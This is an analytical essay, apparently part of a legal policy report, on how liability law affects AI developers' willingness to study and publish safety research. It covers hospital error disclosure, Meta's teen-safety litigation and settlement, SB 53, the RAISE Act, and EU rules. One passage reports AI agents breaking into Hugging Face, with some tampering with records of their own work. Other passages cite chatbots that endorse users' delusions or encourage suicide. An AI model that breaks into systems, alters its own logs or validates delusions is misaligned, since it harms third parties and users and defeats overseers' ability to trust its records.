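Hospitals have better figures on how admitting fault affects an institution's legal bills. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors, which many doctors and risk managers worried would invite lawsuits. If its own investigation finds an error, it admits fault and offers compensation. Otherwise, it explains why it found none and defends the claim if necessary. By February 2003 it had fully combined this programme with its work on patient safety.

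Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change. They counted any request for compensation as a claim and could not separate claims started by the patient's side from those the hospital started by disclosing what had happened.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
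| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average liability cost per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

New claims fell by about 36 percent, though the confidence interval runs from 5 to 56 percent. Lawsuits accounted for most of the drop, and the smaller drop in other claims could have been due to chance.

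The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The hospital also changed several things at once by disclosing errors, offering money and trying to prevent repeat errors, so patients may have sued less because they had been paid or because fewer were hurt. It employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to settle in the institution's name. The researchers concluded only that a hospital can run such a programme without increasing its claims and costs.

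A later study by Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, covered more hospitals and followed cases from 2013 to 2015. Only 5 percent led to malpractice claims or lawsuits, and the median payment was $75,000. HealthyWomen's *Apologies go long way when medical errors occur* puts the sample at 989 cases in six hospitals and the national median for successful malpractice suits at about $225,000. Comparing the two medians makes the programme look better than it should, since people who win lawsuits have probably suffered worse injuries on average. The 5 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same patients would have sued if the hospitals had said nothing. In 91 percent of the cases, the patient did not qualify for compensation.

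Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, added the missing comparison between trends at four Massachusetts hospitals with the programme and trends at similar hospitals without it. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. But LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, reported three serious flaws in the statistics. Members of the original team stated that they had not intended a causal analysis, which LeCraw and colleagues welcomed in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*. The safest reading is that several hospitals admitted their errors for years without seeing the rise in claims they had feared.

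This would only partly reassure an AI developer's lawyer. A hospital tells one patient about one error and can offer to pay at the same meeting, whereas a developer that publishes a failure rate tells everyone, including former users it cannot identify and has no plan to compensate. Some of those users may first learn from the paper that the chatbot had a fault. The Michigan result would apply more directly to a developer that found dangerous conversations in its records, contacted the people concerned and offered them compensation.

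### What happened to Meta's research

Social media is the closest recent case, because it also involves software that companies change constantly, harm to users' mental health, and evidence that the companies largely control. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on subjects including Instagram's effects on teenage girls. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, Meta, which owns both services, then sharply cut its internal research and data sharing. The leak brought bad publicity and political attention as well as lawsuits, so the cut cannot be attributed to liability alone.

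In September 2025, current and former Meta employees made more direct allegations and gave Congress documents about research on the company's virtual-reality products. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of young people's safety. The documents reportedly included advice to describe findings in vaguer language and to involve lawyers in sensitive research so that legal privilege would protect communications about it. Meta replied that the employees had built a false narrative from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

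Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can approve 180 studies and still have its lawyers remove the most damaging question from some of them. To test the allegation, an outsider would need the original proposals and drafts as well as the number of approvals. If the employees are right, their account is the best evidence so far that fear of legal exposure restricted a technology company's safety research.

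Juries were hearing about research that Meta had already done. The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned the head of Instagram about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had conducted with the University of Chicago. According to TechCrunch's coverage, the survey found that parental supervision had little association with how well teenagers controlled their social media use, and that teenagers who had been through more difficult events controlled it less well. Lanier could use these results to argue that Meta knew which children were most at risk and could not leave the problem to their parents.

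In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Because the judge had already dismissed the product claims, the case depended on the companies' conduct. That made evidence of what they knew particularly valuable, though nobody can say how much any one study influenced the jurors.

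A New Mexico jury had reached a $375 million verdict against Meta the day before. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, the jury found that Meta hid the full scope of the mental-health harms its apps caused. Together, the two verdicts might convince a company that doing research is dangerous, but they give it little reason to think that hiding the results is safe.

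### The states' trial and settlement

The trial that four states brought against Meta in Oakland in August 2026 produced useful testimony on how lawsuits affect safety work. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's "teen mental well-being team" in 2022 and 2023, found that only 0.165 percent of teenagers had turned on an optional prompt to take a break after long scrolling. According to Platformer, he testified that when he raised this with his manager, he learned that the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits".

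If that account is right, the threat of litigation led Meta to fund a safety team but gave the company little reason to care whether the team's features worked. The account rests on one employee's memory of one conversation. Still, a jury could use a figure like the adoption rate to tell a real safeguard from a token one, and the public learned that figure because Volichenko had to answer questions in court.

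Other evidence concerned the cost of a safer design. In 2020 Meta tested hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts, after research linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers. Meta has long called the results inconclusive. The states alleged that Meta estimated the change would reduce advertising revenue by 1 percent and then declined to make it the default. Plaintiffs applying Hand's formula rarely get the company's own estimate of B, the cost of the precaution.

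The states also alleged that Meta's researchers tried hard to avoid finding users under 13 in their studies. This resembles the deliberate ignorance Wagner described, but the legal incentive was different. Federal law requires a company to get parents' permission before collecting data from children under 13, and the states' case relied on Meta's actual knowledge that it had such users. Counting them would have created evidence of a privacy violation even if no one had been hurt.

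On August 26, Meta agreed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories, and about $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that roughly $5 billion of the larger sum depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If the court approves the settlement, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default and limit their time on its apps. Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that other platforms will now find it harder to argue that such measures cannot be implemented.

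The settlement could produce more information than the trial did. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data, and internal documents and communications, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that a court order will prohibit Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

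Much of what the auditor learns may stay private. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says the public will get summaries, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. JURIST also says the auditor will have access to nonprivileged material. The auditor may therefore never see a sensitive study if Meta's lawyers direct it, a practice the whistleblowers say the company encouraged.

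The social media cases therefore support both sides of the argument. Litigation revealed research, adoption rates and cost estimates that Meta had not volunteered, but the legal threat may also have made its later research more guarded. The test of hidden likes took place in 2020, but the states did not sue until 2023 and the trial did not begin until 2026. A chatbot developer might replace its model a dozen times in six years, so evidence that arrives this slowly can help people win compensation for an old design but does little to warn users of the current one. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not get five to seven years to work out how to protect children.

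### What AI companies have published since 2025

OpenAI's record is the easiest to examine because its disclosures can be compared before and after the Raines sued in August 2025. The company disclosed more about the subject of the families' lawsuits after *Raine* than before. Within about three months of the suit, it had extended its published tests to emotional reliance and to mental-health crises other than suicide and self-harm, and had estimated how many users show signs of a crisis. It published further results on long conversations in 2026.

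The lawsuit may not have caused the increase. OpenAI had begun some of this work before the Raines sued, and it was also under pressure from the press and parents. Its later publications are also favorable to a defendant, since they mostly report that a new version gives fewer unsafe replies than an old one. OpenAI's study of March 2025, which linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness, was riskier to publish because it looked for effects on people. A company worried about liability might well publish more tests of its chatbot's replies and do fewer studies of what happens to its users, but so might a company that simply wanted good publicity.

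Transparency across the industry has declined on at least one broad measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every company became that much more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and the use and effects of their models.

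Liability for injuries could explain only part of that pattern. Revealing training data may help authors sue a company for copyright infringement, a legal risk unrelated to safer design. Revealing how much computing a company used mostly helps its competitors. Only silence about the effects on users fits the theory that companies are hiding evidence from injured people, and even that has other explanations, including users' privacy and the cost of the research.

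System cards were also late or missing before *Raine*. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Haste and the companies' own definitions of a major release seem more likely causes than fear of litigation, though Google was already a defendant in *Garcia*.

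The largest wave of lawsuits is also very recent. Bernard and Hendrix list thirteen complaints against OpenAI from October 13 and 14, 2026 alone. If these suits discourage publication, the effect would barely be visible yet.

One disclosure from the summer of 2026 is evidence against the theory that legal risk keeps companies silent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, both OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published investigations. According to Platformer, METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that some found ways to tamper with the records of their own work. These details were embarrassing for OpenAI and legally useful to others. But because the incident had an outside victim, it was a weaker test of OpenAI's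 openness than a fault that only the company had noticed would have been.

### Silence for other reasons

Companies have legitimate reasons unrelated to lawsuits for withholding safety research. Criminals can use a paper that explains how to bypass a filter against biological weapons, and a study of a training method may help rivals build a more capable model.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible here, since figures on the pace of research would be of little use to someone suing over a chatbot's advice. Withholding the evidence serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests,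 and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more. METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing, which they don't learn when a company edits its own paper.

The topics a company omits are therefore a rough guide to its motive. Fear of liability should make it say less about injuries, safeguards it rejected and what its managers knew. Competition should make it say less about methods and computing, and security concerns should make it say less about weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Topic is no help in identifying the motive when the same information raises all three concerns. For example, a report that a crisis filter misses certain phrases could help a plaintiff, a rival, and a teenager trying to get past the filter.

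### Evidence that would isolate the effect of liability

A company can publish more safety studies after a lawsuit while also holding more back, so comparing publication counts is not enough. Suppose a laboratory completes 40 safety studies in the year before families begin to sue and publishes 30 of them. The next year it completes 60 and publishes 36. An outsider sees six more papers, but the share published has fallen from 75 to 60 percent. To measure suppression, a researcher needs to know how many studies the company finished, and ideally how many its staff proposed. Those figures could come from discovery for companies being sued, and from auditors with access to internal files for others. Records of who blocked a paper, and why, would help distinguish legal objections from security ones.

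Researchers could also compare topics within one company. Suppose it published ten studies a year on users in distress and ten on cyberattacks, and after families sued over distress, the numbers rose to 14 and 18. If research on the two topics would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the lawsuits reduced the number of published distress studies by four a year, even though the company published more of them than before. That assumption is questionable because lawsuits and newspapers tend to cover the same topics, and publicity alone might have increased distress research. Adding a second developer with similar press coverage but no lawsuits would strengthen the comparison.

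A change in the law would be better still, because it can alter the legal risk without altering the technology. For example, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu of 36 American states that had barred patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Malpractice payments there were 13 percent lower than in states without such a law. The study didn't measure how often doctors admitted mistakes, but a similar design could track disclosure.

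AI is harder to study this way because a developer publishes the same system card for every state. Researchers would have to compare disclosures before and after a legal change. The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the San Francisco court may decide whether ChatGPT is a product. If the court rules that it is, plaintiffs there could use later safety improvements to prove a defect under *Ault*, which would make publishing improvements riskier for OpenAI. Researchers could then check whether OpenAI began to describe its improvements in less detail, and whether developers facing no such suits did the same.

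## Legal rules that could protect publication without excusing unsafe design

Ideally, the law would leave a developer better off if it studied a danger, published the results and adopted the remedy than if it did none of these things. Ordinary negligence law often does not, as the example of the $30 million filter showed. Legislators and scholars have proposed several corrections, but a rule that protects developers who study a danger from liability can also protect those who ignore one.

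### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish some safety information. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can publish this information in a system card, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

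These duties cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. In the hypothetical, the chatbot harmed one man over three months, and SB 53 does not require a company to publish anything about delusions.

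He could not sue for a breach of the law either, because only the state's attorney general can collect its penalties. But SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact. A company that obeys it can still be negligent, and an injured person can use the published documents as evidence. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, provided the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That rule might help the victims of a cyberattack by a runaway model, but it would not help the man.

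Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. They must normally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Plaintiffs therefore learn that the missing passage exists and can ask for it in discovery. They will learn much less about models that a company uses only internally, because summaries of the risk assessments for those models go to a state office in confidence. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments removed this material from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that expects a frank disclosure to cost it more than $1 million in court may prefer to risk the penalty.

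New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk the same way, but New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. The amendments, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), expressly create no private right to sue but, like SB 53, preserve existing remedies. They also let the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements. The department could therefore ask for more detail without a new statute, though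 it would have trouble applying a law about catastrophes to one user's breakdown.

Both states punish a developer for departing from its own framework. This makes the developer more likely to keep its promises, but it also gives it a reason to promise less.

The European Union relies more on private record-keeping. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice*. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

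The code covers individual injuries better than the American statutes do. A company that has signed it must report to the authorities within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within fifteen days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The final report must identify the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed, which is close to what a plaintiff's expert would want to know. However, the report goes to regulators, not to the family. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but the code does not require a court to ignore the report's contents.

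The code's definitions could also help someone who relies on a new paper. "Best practice" means what developers already accept, while "state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology beyond that. Companies that sign the code recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. Choi thinks a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, but an American plaintiff could cite a defendant's signature as evidence that it had accepted a higher standard. The company would answer that the code concerns systemic risks, although the code lists public mental health among the examples to consider.

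### Privileges and safe harbours

Legislators could also encourage research by limiting its use in court. The usual model is the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under it, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally cannot obtain the analysis or use it as evidence. The organisation can pool reports from many hospitals and share the lessons without naming anyone. The act does not protect the patient's medical record or other original records.

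A similar law for AI would let developers send test results and near misses to a designated body, which would publish combined findings. Developers would then have less reason to avoid studying a danger. But the privilege could hurt a chatbot case more than a medical one. A medical record often shows what went wrong in a patient's treatment. The man's transcripts do the same for his conversations, but his design claim also depends on how the chatbot behaves with other people and whether a remedy worked in tests. If the company's own experiment is the only proof of a safer design, a privilege could keep his case from a jury in Texas. Courts have mostly refused to create such a privilege for ordinary corporate safety reviews, partly because it would hide this sort of evidence.

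A narrower privilege could protect researchers' candid discussion of why a model failed, but the company would still have to hand over the failure rates, which it most fears disclosing, and the list of remedies the researchers tested.

Neither version of the privilege would help a company much if it wants to publish under its own name, since a privilege protects confidential material. A legislature could instead treat a safety paper somewhat as Rule 407 treats a repair. For example, plaintiffs could not use the paper to prove its publisher was negligent if the publisher adopted the remedy within six months. They could still use it against the publisher's rivals. This would help the first company to publish, which bears most of the legal risk. But people already hurt by the older version of the product would lose some of their best evidence.

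Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a milder reform. A statute could require developers to investigate and document risks, and specify that doing so counts as evidence that they were not negligent. Injured people could still use all their evidence, and the jury would decide how much credit the company deserved, which might not reassure a cautious lawyer much.

A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company from liability if it follows approved standards. Kierans and colleagues favour a version modelled on nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an American reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers that keep thorough safety records and reward them with a cap on liability. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly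 reduce a nuclear operator's exposure. They acknowledge that a cap limits what victims can recover and does not make an accident less likely.

The main weakness of a safe harbour is that its standards become outdated. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies would have less reason to exceed the approved standard, so safety practice could stop improving. In the eight weeks between August and October 2025, OpenAI greatly improved how its chatbot handled people in distress. If regulators had approved the August version's safeguards as the standard for two years, a rival could have ignored the October results and kept its immunity. Developers might publish freely under such a rule, since their papers could no longer be used against them, but other companies would have less reason to act on what they read.

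### Strict liability and inferences from a malfunction

Another approach is to let injured people win without proving that a safer design was feasible. Weil would do this by holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable. One of his reasons is that courts in negligence cases ask whether someone did something carefully and seldom ask whether they should have done it at all. A lorry driver who takes a longer road because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call his choice of route negligent. Weil fears that developers will likewise escape liability when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court could not name a precaution they should have taken.

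Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This answers Weil for an extremely dangerous model, but less well for a chatbot that helps millions of people and badly harms a few, since a jury could not easily say that nobody should use it.

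Ramakrishnan would instead keep the negligence requirement but let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, or one that validates a user's clear delusion that people close to him mean to murder him. The second example is similar to what happened to the man. The idea comes from the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which courts apply to accidents that do not ordinarily happen without negligence.

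The inference could take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, the man could get his case to the jury without expert evidence of carelessness, and jurors could accept or reject the inference. In the stronger form, they would have to find the company careless unless it proved otherwise. In both, he would still have to prove causation. The company could use its research to show that it had been careful, while a company that had never looked for the danger would have little evidence to offer.

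One objection is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating will uncover less about how companies behave. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep them investigating. He also thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an inquiry that mainly benefits the public.

He lists several penalties that legislatures could add. A developer that lost a case would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover or disclose the harm, or had not employed credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if the company had not employed such investigators.

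This comparison of the rules uses the hypothetical filter, which, as before, costs $30 million and cuts injuries from 20 to 12, at $5 million per injury. The chances of winning are again invented. Under ordinary negligence, each plaintiff has a 20 percent chance, rising to 50 percent if the company studied the danger and did nothing. Under strict liability, the chance is 40 percent without the company's research and 80 percent with it. Under the malfunction inference, it is 45 percent against a company that never studied the problem and otherwise the same as under ordinary negligence. The last row multiplies damages by two and a half for a company that never investigated.

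| Rule | Never studies the danger | Studies it and adopts the filter | Studies it and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $20 million | $42 million | $50 million |
| Privilege for the study | $20 million | $42 million | $20 million |
| Safe harbour that doesn't require the filter | $0 | $30 million | $0 |
| Strict liability | $40 million | $78 million | $80 million |
| Malfunction inference | $45 million | $42 million | $50 million |
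| Extra damages for not investigating | $50 million | $42 million | $50 million |

With a privilege, the company loses nothing by studying the danger, but the filter is still $22 million too expensive. The safe harbour gives the company even less reason to add the filter, because it pays nothing for leaving it out.

In the strict liability row, the company saves $38 million by never studying the danger, compared with $22 million under ordinary negligence. This illustrates one of Ramakrishnan's objections, that strict liability gives companies a stronger motive to avoid evidence of causation. The objection is much weaker when victims already have good evidence. If transcripts gave plaintiffs an 80 percent chance of winning without the company's help, never studying the danger would cost the company $80 million, and it would do slightly better to study the danger and adopt the filter. Strict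 liability therefore suits sudden, well-recorded injuries better than loneliness that builds up over years.

Only the last two rules make studying the danger and adopting the filter the cheapest choice. The margin for the malfunction inference is just $3 million, so a small change in the invented probabilities would reverse that result. Extra damages have a wider margin, but a court can award them only if plaintiffs win, so a company whose victims never discover what hurt them would pay nothing extra. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability rules can fully overcome companies' motive not to study the danger.

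### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), combines several of these ideas. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, which some American states would not compensate without a physical injury. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

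Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. A rival's safeguard can help show what safety people are entitled to expect, but a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later.

European claimants have traditionally had much less access than Americans to an opponent's files. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that, under the directive, a court can order disclosure once a claim is "plausible". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect confidential information. A published study showing that similar chatbots endorse delusions could help make a claim plausible, which would allow the court to order the company to disclose its unpublished tests. If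 the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use, a rule much like the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. They must presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that claimants must argue, but need not prove, that they face such difficulty, and cites machine learning as a technology that may cause it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

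A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The test is objective and refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, contrasted an American university's study in an international English-language journal with a Manchurian researcher's study in a local Chinese-language journal, which a manufacturer could fairly miss.

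By that standard, AI safety papers are extremely accessible, since most are free to read online in English and developers' own staff write many of them. A paper that exposes the danger can defeat the defence even if it offers no remedy, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, whereas American courts ask whether anyone could have fixed it. For example, the 2023 studies of sycophancy tested no fix for a chatbot that endorses delusions, which weakens them as proof of a feasible design, but a European claimant could use them to argue that the underlying fault was already discoverable. The developer would reply that agreeing with a wrong answer about a poem is a different defect from agreeing that a user's family is plotting against him. That reply would be much weaker against a study of delusional conversations.

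The defence also affects whether companies study dangers and publish what they find. A developer gains little by refusing to study a danger that others have already described, and a company that publishes can lose the defence for itself and its rivals. But if every company kept quiet and universities found nothing, companies could still use the defence. The directive provides for compensation, not punishment, so evidence that managers knew of a danger should add less to what a company pays than it would in California.

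### Approval before release and outside assessors

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed government rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. One of his reasons is that lawsuits can make a company more reckless. If a developer learns it has caused a disaster it can't pay for, it may take further risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment.

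Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability influences each company through its own estimate of its risks. The developer that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to release its model and will see the least reason to study or fix it. A regulator that required the same tests of every developer would not depend on that developer's judgment.

Congress has not passed such a law. By December 4, 2026, members had made three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

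The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would fit an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system better than a chatbot that harms its own user, so the man would probably still depend on ordinary negligence and product law. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

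Some companies already admit outside assessors voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says these organizations will publish independently within an agreed scope, though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

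An assessor with this access can find a study that the company never published, or ask why nobody did one. The assessor cannot make the company adopt a remedy, but a public report that a tested safeguard went unused would help plaintiffs, so companies may hesitate to give assessors access. Plaintiffs could also demand an assessor's notes, and a small nonprofit might struggle to pay the legal fees. Ramakrishnan suggests that nonprofit safety testers should perhaps have complete immunity from liability.

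A legislature could go further and protect the assessor's working notes while leaving the company's own records open to discovery. The patient safety law makes a similar distinction between analysis and original records. This rule would work better here than a privilege for the developer's research, because the man could still obtain the company's test results and its lawyers would have less reason to fear a frank conversation with an assessor. But he would benefit only if the assessors looked at injuries like his. METR's recent assessments of Anthropic concerned the pace of AI research and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, so for now studies of users in distress depend largely on the company or on researchers who lack its records.
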